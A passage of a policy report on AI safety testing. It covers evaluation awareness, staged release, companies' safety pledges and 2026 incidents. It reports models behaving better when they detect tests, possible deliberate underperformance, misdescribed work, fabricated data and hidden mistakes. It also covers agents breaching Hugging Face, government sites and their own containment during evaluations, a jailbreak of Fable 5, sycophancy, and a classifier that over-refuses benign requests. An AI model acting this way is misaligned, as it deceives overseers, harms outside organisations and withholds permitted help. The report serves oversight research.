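Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can grow during training. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that as Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of tests in which the model wrote that it was being tested rose from 20% to 80%. The paper also cites work on OpenAI's o3, in which reasoning about the test emerged from training aimed only at improving the model's abilities. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting written mentions gives only a minimum.

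Other researchers show a model the record of a conversation and ask whether it came from a test or from real use, then score the answers on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 experiment of this kind with 1,000 transcripts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models using tools to carry out tasks. Human reviewers scored 0.996 on those transcripts. The clues included artificial web pages and unusual formatting, and some models named the exact benchmark. All the models guessed "test" too often.

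Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models and newer material. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones. The results also depended on the wording of the question and on which model had written the transcript, so small differences between models may mean little.

A model that can spot a test may not change its behaviour because of it. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) examined six models at OpenAI. They compared results from one test, which measured whether a model respects warnings it comes across while working, with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six models did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió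 que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). If they had been on their best behaviour during tests, they should have done better there.

The models wrote that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the tests, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference on its own, but what the model thought the test was for did matter. According to Infobae, models that correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions. Presumably the latter took the genuine warnings for tricks. Hsu and Arnesen confirmed the effect by telling models the right or wrong purpose, which moved the success rate in opposite directions. The matches between tests and real cases were approximate, and six models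 from one company are a small sample.

A small experiment with Anthropic's Fable 5.2 found the more worrying pattern, in which a model cheats less when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) measured how often the model cheated on a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line, which said the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, cut the rate from 34% to 7%. For the preceding model, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Because the line also revealed roughly what the benchmark measured, the result is compatible with the OpenAI study.

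Fable 5.2 had also cheated on almost none of the other tasks in the set, but on closer inspection peralice found that it had misdescribed some of its solutions. It also cheated on an ordinary programming task. The work took a couple of days and the author calls it very tentative, but it shows how a better score can make a model look more honest than it is.

In Anthropic's published measurements, researchers look at a model's internal activity for signs that it regards a situation as a test, and a second model then judges whether this affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the second model found such an effect in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. Anthropic did not say whether those choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much, so readers can't tell how to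 adjust the safety scores.

Models might also hide abilities. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari writes that Anthropic warned in its 2026 risk report that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, perhaps to improve its chances of release or reduce monitoring. Anthropic also accepts that models may recognise tests more often than its researchers can detect.

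More realistic tests help for a while. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes three approaches: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and auditing by adversarial AI agents. It warns that newer models notice inconsistent tool responses and obstacles that look planted, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation can look artificial to the next. Even simulations built from real conversations can be recognizable as tests. The auditing agents found models that had used other people's credentials and fabricated records, which suggests that a determined search can still find serious faults.

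### Limits that a government would share

A government laboratory's tests could miss the same problems as a company's. Running 10,000 tests without a failure would support the same upper limit of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate, and a model might detect the tests just as easily. The laboratory's staff could also overlook one of the model's abilities or approve a version that someone later modified. A certificate could therefore mean at most that an examiner found the remaining risk acceptable on the available evidence, not that the model is free of dangerous failures.

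The company's control over testing creates other limits. The company decides how long testing lasts, how hard to push the model and which scoring rule to use, and it may shorten testing to meet a launch date. METR published all three of its estimates, but a developer that wanted its model to look less capable could report only the 11.3-hour estimate. A regulator could set a minimum level of testing effort and require companies to publish results under every reasonable scoring rule.

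GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour somewhat reassured METR because it was fairly obvious and OpenAI's monitoring had caught it. If a later model seemed much better behaved, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. METR says a normal test before release cannot rule this out because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. A government could demand that access by law, whereas METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and depended on what OpenAI agreed to share.

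OpenAI could discover the gap between tests and real use only because it holds the Codex records, an advantage that an outsider would struggle to match. A government examiner who saw only the test results would have overestimated how often the six models ignored warnings in practice, and might have held back a model for a fault that the test exaggerated.

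## How staged release works and what it has taught

A company that releases a model in stages tries to gather evidence from real use, such as OpenAI's Codex records, while the model's faults can affect only a few people.

### The stages and the feedback loop

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places AI systems on a scale from fully closed, where only the developer can use them, to fully open, where anyone can download every part. A complete staged release would have five steps, though companies often skip some.

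| Stage | Who can use the model | What the developer can observe | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff | Whatever staff do with it | Yes |
| Vetted partners | Selected organisations | Partners' reports and some usage records | Yes |
| Limited preview | People from a waiting list, or a small share of users | Usage records, ratings and complaints | Yes |
| General access | Anyone who signs up | The same, in volumes that nobody can read by hand | Yes, at a cost to customers who rely on it |
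| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the files | Little beyond what people choose to publish | No |

At each stage before open weights, the developer gives a new group access to the model, monitors what they do, looks for signs of harm and corrects the model or its safeguards. It then decides whether to widen access, wait or withdraw. Stages have no standard length. Solaiman notes that serious research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. That can be a long time for a developer to wait, because a rival may release a better model within a month.

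The release of GPT-3, an ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT, shows this loop working. OpenAI opened the model to a small group of developers and researchers in June 2020. OpenAI was most worried about propaganda, so it capped the length of the model's answers. A pilot study found that the cap had little effect on rule-breaking, according to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). OpenAI also caught hundreds of people misusing the model, many for purposes it had not expected or had thought would be rare, such as advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies.

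Laboratory testing probably would not have produced that list. But OpenAI kept a waiting list for most of those two years and dropped it only once it believed it could catch misuse, so it learned most of this from customers while access was still limited.

### What the loop needs

For staged release to work, the developer has to be able to see the harm and trace it to its own model. Customers may complain about a rude answer, but someone who gets help with a weapon has every reason to keep quiet. Solaiman points out that tracing harm to a model can be difficult after release. For example, a fraudulent email doesn't show which program wrote it.

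Staged release also depends on harm staying small while the number of users is small. Rudeness or wrong tax advice can do about a millionth as much damage with fifty users as with fifty million, but a model that can help design a pathogen may cause serious harm with only one user.

Finally, the harm has to be reversible. Restoring an earlier version of a model stops the fault from recurring, but it doesn't help a person who has already acted on bad advice.

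A developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights, the numbers produced by training that a computer needs to run the model. Anyone with a copy can run it on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor its use, ban users or add safeguards. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone delete the old one, so anything it learns after release can protect only people who choose the new version.

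A developer that plans to publish a model's weights later must keep them secure until then. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted release. Solaiman emphasises that open weights let many more outsiders study a model and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Large models also need expensive hardware, which limits who can run them. Even so, a developer cannot withdraw a model once its weights are public.

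### OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), published three weeks after GPT-4's release, makes much the same case for releasing models gradually and learning from their use that Altman put to the Senate the following month. It also says that OpenAI designs safeguards in response to what people actually do with its models, and that people who have used a system can take a more informed part in debates about it. In the same statement, OpenAI called for regulation to ensure that developers carry out rigorous safety evaluations, so it was not yet offering iterative deployment as a replacement for government rules.

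OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) contrasts two views of how AI progresses. On the first, AI will jump suddenly from toy problems to changing the world. Today's models would teach us little about the dangerous one, and the best a developer could do is practise by treating weak models with more caution than they need. OpenAI says it took this approach to GPT-2. On the second view, which OpenAI now holds, progress is continuous and each model is a modest step beyond the last, so the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

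That conclusion holds only if each improvement in a model is small in its consequences as well as in its test scores. A model's abilities can improve steadily while the danger rises abruptly. If a cyberattack takes ten steps and a model can do nine, an amateur using it still fails. A slightly better model that can do all ten makes the amateur dangerous, and years of watching amateurs fail would have given the developer little practice at stopping them.

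OpenAI accepts part of this. It says that earlier models give useful but not definitive insights, and that a future model's risks may become unacceptable even given its benefits. It might then confine the model to a controlled setting, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the AI developed instead of the AI itself. Iterative deployment could therefore amount to a closed trial for the most dangerous models.

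### GPT-2: nine months of waiting

OpenAI feared malicious use of GPT-2, which could write plausible paragraphs of text, so in February 2019 it released only a small version with 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. A version with 355 million followed in May and one with 774 million in August. OpenAI released the full model, with about 1.5 billion, on 5 November (Synced, 2019). *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the experiment, explains that the gaps gave researchers time to study risks and benefits as the models grew.

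Four research organisations studied the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and the unreleased full model. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. OpenAI took the small increase between the two largest versions as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism.

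OpenAI also built a detector, which identified about 95% of the text generated by the full model. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a detector would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy to be used in practice. Through its monitoring, OpenAI found discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no instances of misuse, and in November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

That finding is weak because people were running the released versions on their own computers and nobody could reliably recognise the output, so much misuse could have gone unnoticed. OpenAI admitted that it could not be aware of all threats. It was also losing control, because by August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. OpenAI could delay the release of a larger version, but it could not recall one that people had already downloaded.

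Most of what OpenAI learned from the staged release of GPT-2 could have come from a closed trial, and much of it did. The studies of credibility and propaganda required only that researchers have access to the model. OpenAI needed a public release only to learn whether people would misuse the model, and this was the question it could answer least well through monitoring.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

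On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users that was sycophantic: it told people what they wanted to hear. It praised their ideas, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that it had supported delusions and destructive plans.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to a combination of changes that each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers that earned a thumbs-up from users, who sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

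| Check before launch | What it indicated |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of behaviour | Generally good results, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests | The model met the bar, though these tests focused mostly on malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | People seemed to like the new version |
| Staff trying the model by hand | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |

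OpenAI sided with the users and launched. It watched early use for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at the time at 500 million people a week.

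OpenAI corrected the problem quickly. It helped that users could see the flattery in their own conversations, that the timing pointed to one update, and that OpenAI still had the old version. But the small trial, which should have protected everyone else, made matters worse because it measured whether people liked the model, and the fault was that the model had become too eager to please them. Trying a model on a few people first doesn't help if the company measures the wrong thing and treats the result as permission to continue.

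OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when user trials look good, and planned an "alpha" phase for volunteers in some cases. It also recognised that many people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier.

A closed trial could probably have caught this fault. OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, its researchers were studying related problems, and some testers had noticed something odd. Public use showed how serious the problem was, and perhaps persuaded OpenAI to give testers' impressions more weight. OpenAI draws a more favourable lesson, that real use helps it spot subtle changes in tone which tests miss. That may be true in general, but in this case the company overruled a warning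 from its own testers.

### Claude Mythos Preview: a trial behind closed doors

Anthropic decided in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at breaking into software for a public release. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, which gave the model to about 50 organisations so they could find flaws in their own systems before attackers did. The organisations included Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026).

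Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic regards Mythos Preview as continuing a long-term trend, which fits the continuous view of progress. But anyone who had used Opus 4.6's results in Firefox to plan for the next model would have been badly unprepared.

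Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. The scan found far more flaws than have been repaired.

| Open-source flaws, as of 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, mostly at six independent security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and high or critical | 1,094 |
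| High or critical flaws reported to the software's maintainers, some without a prior human check | 530 |
| Reported high or critical flaws known to be patched | 75 |

The model was usually right that a flaw existed, but it overstated the severity of many. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, about 6% of the flaws reported to maintainers, regardless of severity, had been patched.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier welcomed the discoveries but found it suspicious that almost nothing had been fixed. He objected to Anthropic's withholding the details and asking for trust, and he denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Anthropic has a fair reason for withholding the details, since publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, and the software industry normally waits 90 days. It attributes the lack of fixes to overloaded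 volunteer maintainers, some of whom had asked it to report bugs more slowly. But without the details, outsiders can't check the figure of 10,000. The open-source results are better supported because independent firms examined most of the sample.

Anthropic had learned without public use that fixing flaws was now harder than finding them. A public release would have let attackers search for the same flaws while most remained unfixed.

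The trial was not completely closed, however. *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026) reported that a small group in a private online forum got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Later that month, Anthropic proposed admitting about 70 more organisations, for a total of roughly 120, and the White House objected. Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model* reported that officials cited security, and that some also feared Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without slowing the government's own work. The objection seems to have combined two different motives, protecting the public and protecting the government's own access.

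On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic announced that it was extending access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, about twice the number officials had opposed adding. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new organisations included operators of power, water and health services, and each had to meet security requirements before getting access.

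In both rounds, the company chose the participants and officials made their objections in private. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access. Such a board could pick participants who would use the model in more varied ways, and testers could publish unflattering results without fearing that the developer would cut off their access.

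### Who suspended Claude Fable 5

In its 2 June announcement, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other company had developed safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-level hacking abilities to the general public. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has heavy safeguards, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a few trusted partners. The public release is consistent with the earlier statement if Fable 5's safeguards prevent users from accessing the hacking abilities, but whether they do was soon disputed.

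On Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including the company's foreign employees. The order relied on export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it complied by switching both models off for everyone.

The order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was routine defensive work. In the company's tests, weaker models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 identified the same flaws, and every model tested could reproduce the exploit, even the much older Claude Haiku 4.5.

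If those tests are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. But the tests are the developer's own, and the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging whether the order was proportionate.

A technical fix and two weeks of negotiation ended the suspension. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards. The Commerce Department let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze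 and approve" the model (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*), although no statute required such an approval.

As a side effect of the correction, the new classifier blocks harmless coding requests more often and passes them to a weaker model. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes users complaining that Fable 5 also refused basic questions about biology.

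Amazon's researchers could have found the bypass in a closed trial, since Amazon was already a Glasswing partner and Anthropic could have asked them to attack Fable 5 before launch. Anthropic had already spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms, but wide release brought in more skilled people with fresh ideas. A longer trial with more participants would have had some of the same effect.

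The dispute also exposed a gap that no amount of testing would have filled: nobody had agreed how bad a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale based on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little work does it take to turn it into a real attack?
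- How easily could someone else obtain it?

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score very low on the first question. A scale agreed before launch might not have prevented the suspension, but the company and the officials would have been arguing about the same thing. Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe deployment. It wanted a transparent process set out in law, and it warned that withdrawing models over every narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

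OpenAI faced the same uncertainty that month, when the White House asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. Gold quotes OpenAI as saying that this kind of access process should not "become the long-term default".

### GPT-6 Astra: different stages for different functions

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity before releasing it. The release began on 3 September 2026 with a limited set of organisations, and OpenAI planned to add paying ChatGPT users and business customers within days. The public version refuses advanced requests for help with hacking, and OpenAI reserved the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers. One model can therefore be at two stages at once, open to the public for writing and ordinary programming but still in a vetted trial for hacking. Anthropic had earlier done much the same, using separate names, Fable 5 and Mythos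 5.

OpenAI learned how dangerous Astra's hacking abilities were from tests before release, so it didn't need public use to find this out. Vetted testers can find out how much the unrestricted model helps defenders. Public use is better at revealing which harmless requests the safeguards wrongly refuse, and which tricks a very large number of people will invent to get past them. Those tricks are also the weak point of staged release, because a member of the public with a good enough jailbreak gets the testers' version without anyone approving it.

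## How AI companies have carried out their own safety testing

Red-teaming and staged release protect people only if companies carry them out as promised. The leading developers have made promises to the White House, to governments at a summit in Seoul, and in their own safety frameworks, and researchers have since checked how well the companies kept them. In 2026, a series of accidents forced companies to choose between staying on schedule and stopping.

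### Promises to the White House

Fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Among other things, they agreed to have staff and outsiders red-team their models, report publicly on safety and protect the weights of unreleased models. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on them, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024.

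The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had red-teamed for every kind of risk listed in the commitment, from chemical weapons to harm to society. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score for weight protection as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure is possible, because none of the other five companies scored above 66.7%.

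These scores partly measure how much a company publishes. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish any. A company may also have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-generated images and audio, many of them because they make no models that produce either.

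Two researchers scored each company independently and agreed on 75.6% of the indicators before discussing the rest. Random scoring would have produced agreement on about half. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording, such as a promise to advance privacy that doesn't specify what companies must do. The White House also created no way to monitor whether companies kept their promises.

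### Seoul and the companies' own frameworks

In May 2024, 16 companies signed more specific commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, and four more joined later. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework and set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the strictest promise, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

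Twelve of the 20 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments have published a safety framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, reported in February 2025 that most of the original 16 signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept their commitments.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a review by staff at the research organisation SaferAI, scored the commitments in each of the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practices found among the 12 would score 54%, so most companies could score far higher without developing new practices.

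Almost all of the 12 companies scored near zero on having a process for finding kinds of danger they had not listed in advance, although open-ended red-teaming is well suited to finding them. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Many companies write in their frameworks that they "may consider" drastic steps such as pausing, but don't specify who makes the final decision.

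The SaferAI reviewers scored companies' documents rather than their behaviour, so a careless company that writes well can score higher than a careful one that writes little. The reviewers also deliberately chose a demanding standard. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which placed third.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, had seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators, and no company scored above a C+ overall. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the grades depend largely on public material and that four companies did not answer the institute's survey. Those four, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, ranked lowest, so it is hard to tell how much their low grades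 result from bad practice and how much from not answering the survey.

Mistral objected that the index does not suit its approach of publishing its models' weights, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection is partly valid, since Mistral cannot monitor or withdraw a model once its weights are public, but the company could still publish the framework it promised in Seoul.

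| Company | White House commitments (evidence to the end of 2024) | Own safety framework (2025) | Overall grade (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
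| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | None published | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI come first or second in all three columns, which suggests that the scores reflect a real difference. The lower rankings vary more between scorers. SaferAI put Meta one point above Google, while another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google 20% and Meta 5% because it also counted research and published test reports.

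Good marks also don't guarantee good results. Experts working for the Future of Life Institute used evidence collected up to 3 June 2026 and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. Five weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The experts had identified a relevant weakness, because they recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of using models inside the company before doing so widely, rather than afterwards. That recommendation was more useful than the grade for anticipating the July break-in.

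### Missing and late reports

In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the equivalent of a system card, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. The SaferAI reviewers add that a draft of the framework had included specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, and that Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cybersecurity. The final version, published in August, had no such thresholds. The timing raises the suspicion that xAI removed them because Grok 4 had exceeded them, but doesn't prove it.

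Companies can also release a model before publishing its safety report. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but outside testers worked until late June and the system card came out after that. The delay was partly excusable because OpenAI held back the model's new voice features for longer than the rest. Even so, people who used the text version in the first weeks had no full account of its tests.

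*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project, an advocacy group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including for "loss of control", meaning that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The accusation did not come from the state, but California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. A promise that OpenAI wrote for itself may have become a legal duty, although the SaferAI reviewers think it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

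Chinese developers publish much less about their safety testing. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* describes a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by launch. The companies may have tested in private. The average of 95 releases per company also suggests that the count includes many minor versions, which would not all need a full report. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies. But minor versions cannot explain its finding that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with published tests of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

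It is harder to find out whether companies have shortened their testing. OpenAI (2024) said at the time of the Seoul summit that it would need to allow more time for safety testing before major launches, but it gave no minimum. None of Wang and colleagues' 30 indicators covers how long a company tests, so a developer could cut its testing from six months to one week without lowering its score.

Companies also report accidents unevenly. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six cases from the previous six months in which GPT-5.6 Sol or unreleased models had behaved in unpredictable or worrying ways, including fabricating data and hiding mistakes. According to The Insider's *OpenAI раскрыла шесть случаев «тревожного поведения» своих ИИ-моделей*, the company admitted to having disclosed such cases sporadically and less often than it should have. It promised a new system that would favour disclosure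 even when the importance of a case was unclear. OpenAI deserves credit for the admission, but it means that anyone who judged the company by its earlier disclosures had an incomplete list of cases.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

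A serious argument for this change is that a pause by one company would barely delay the danger. If a cautious developer stopped while its rivals continued, less cautious companies would soon have the most advanced models. The cautious developer would also have less money for safety research and less influence over the other companies.

A developer that has promised to pause only if it is well ahead is least likely to pause when competition is closest. If two developers are level and both have made this promise, neither will pause, even if both have inadequate safeguards and each would willingly stop if the other did. The SaferAI reviewers warned about this in 2025, noting that several companies already measured their risks against competitors' risks, which could allow standards to fall across the companies. A legal requirement on both developers would remove the problem between them, but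 not between them and a developer in another country.

The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the commitment Anthropic signed in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks. That commitment contains no exception for a company whose rivals are close behind.

According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. In its 2024 statement, OpenAI promised not to release a model rated above "Medium" risk until safeguards had lowered the rating to Medium. GPT-6 Astra went on sale with a Critical rating for cybersecurity because OpenAI's current framework allows the release of such a model once the company's leaders judge the safeguards sufficient. The two rules may protect people equally well in practice, but the old one let outsiders check whether the rating had come down.

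Anthropic still showed caution after dropping the pledge in February. Six weeks later, it kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking abilities. In November, a spokesperson said that Anthropic might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", according to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. But the pledge had bound Anthropic to pause under stated conditions, and now the company mostly asks people to trust its judgement. It is also publicly traded, so it would have to overcome shareholders' objections to a costly pause.

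### Harm before any release

The worst known accidents of 2026 happened while companies were training or testing their models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July.

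METR investigated separately and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. That is less sinister than a deliberate campaign against Hugging Face, but the agents still gained access to the company's systems.

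Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three organisations during badly configured evaluations, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency reported that one harmful program made by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

| Incident | What was affected | Who made it public | How the developer responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, 11–13 July | Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, on 16 July | Paused some training, reviewed its agents' past activity and built a new test |
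| Anthropic models, from April | Three organisations | Anthropic, on 30 July | Stopped external hacking evaluations and paused riskier training for several weeks |
| OpenAI agents, summer | Two US government agencies' websites | OpenAI, on 25 September | Warned the agencies |
| OpenAI research model, September | OpenAI's own containment; the model got limited internet access | OpenAI, in September | Paused training and later blocked internet access |

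The incidents involving government websites were milder. At the Department of Education, OpenAI's agents found keys for accessing government data but collected only public information. In a case involving the Securities and Exchange Commission, they posted freely available information elsewhere on the internet without being told to. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) adds that Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, thinks agents that appeared to be OpenAI's also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

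OpenAI has been reviewing its models' activity since July, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI may still find more cases.

A government check made only at public release would have come too late to protect any of these victims. Models start using tools and carrying out tasks long before customers get access to them. Developers often test early versions without safeguards, and in hacking tests they also tell the model to break into systems. If the test environment isn't fully isolated, the model can reach the computers of people who never agreed to take part. One of the three Anthropic models was internal, so an authority that examined only models intended for public release might never have seen it.

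Government testing would not remove this danger, and could add to it. An official laboratory measuring a model's hacking abilities would have to run much the same exercises, and its test environments could also fail to contain the model. To prevent accidents like those of 2026, rules would have to cover how developers and official testers contain a model, how closely they watch it and how quickly they tell the victims of a breach.

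The incidents are also evidence against leaving safety testing to companies. OpenAI and Anthropic score best in the studies of voluntary commitments, but both failed to contain their models during their own tests.

### OpenAI's pauses

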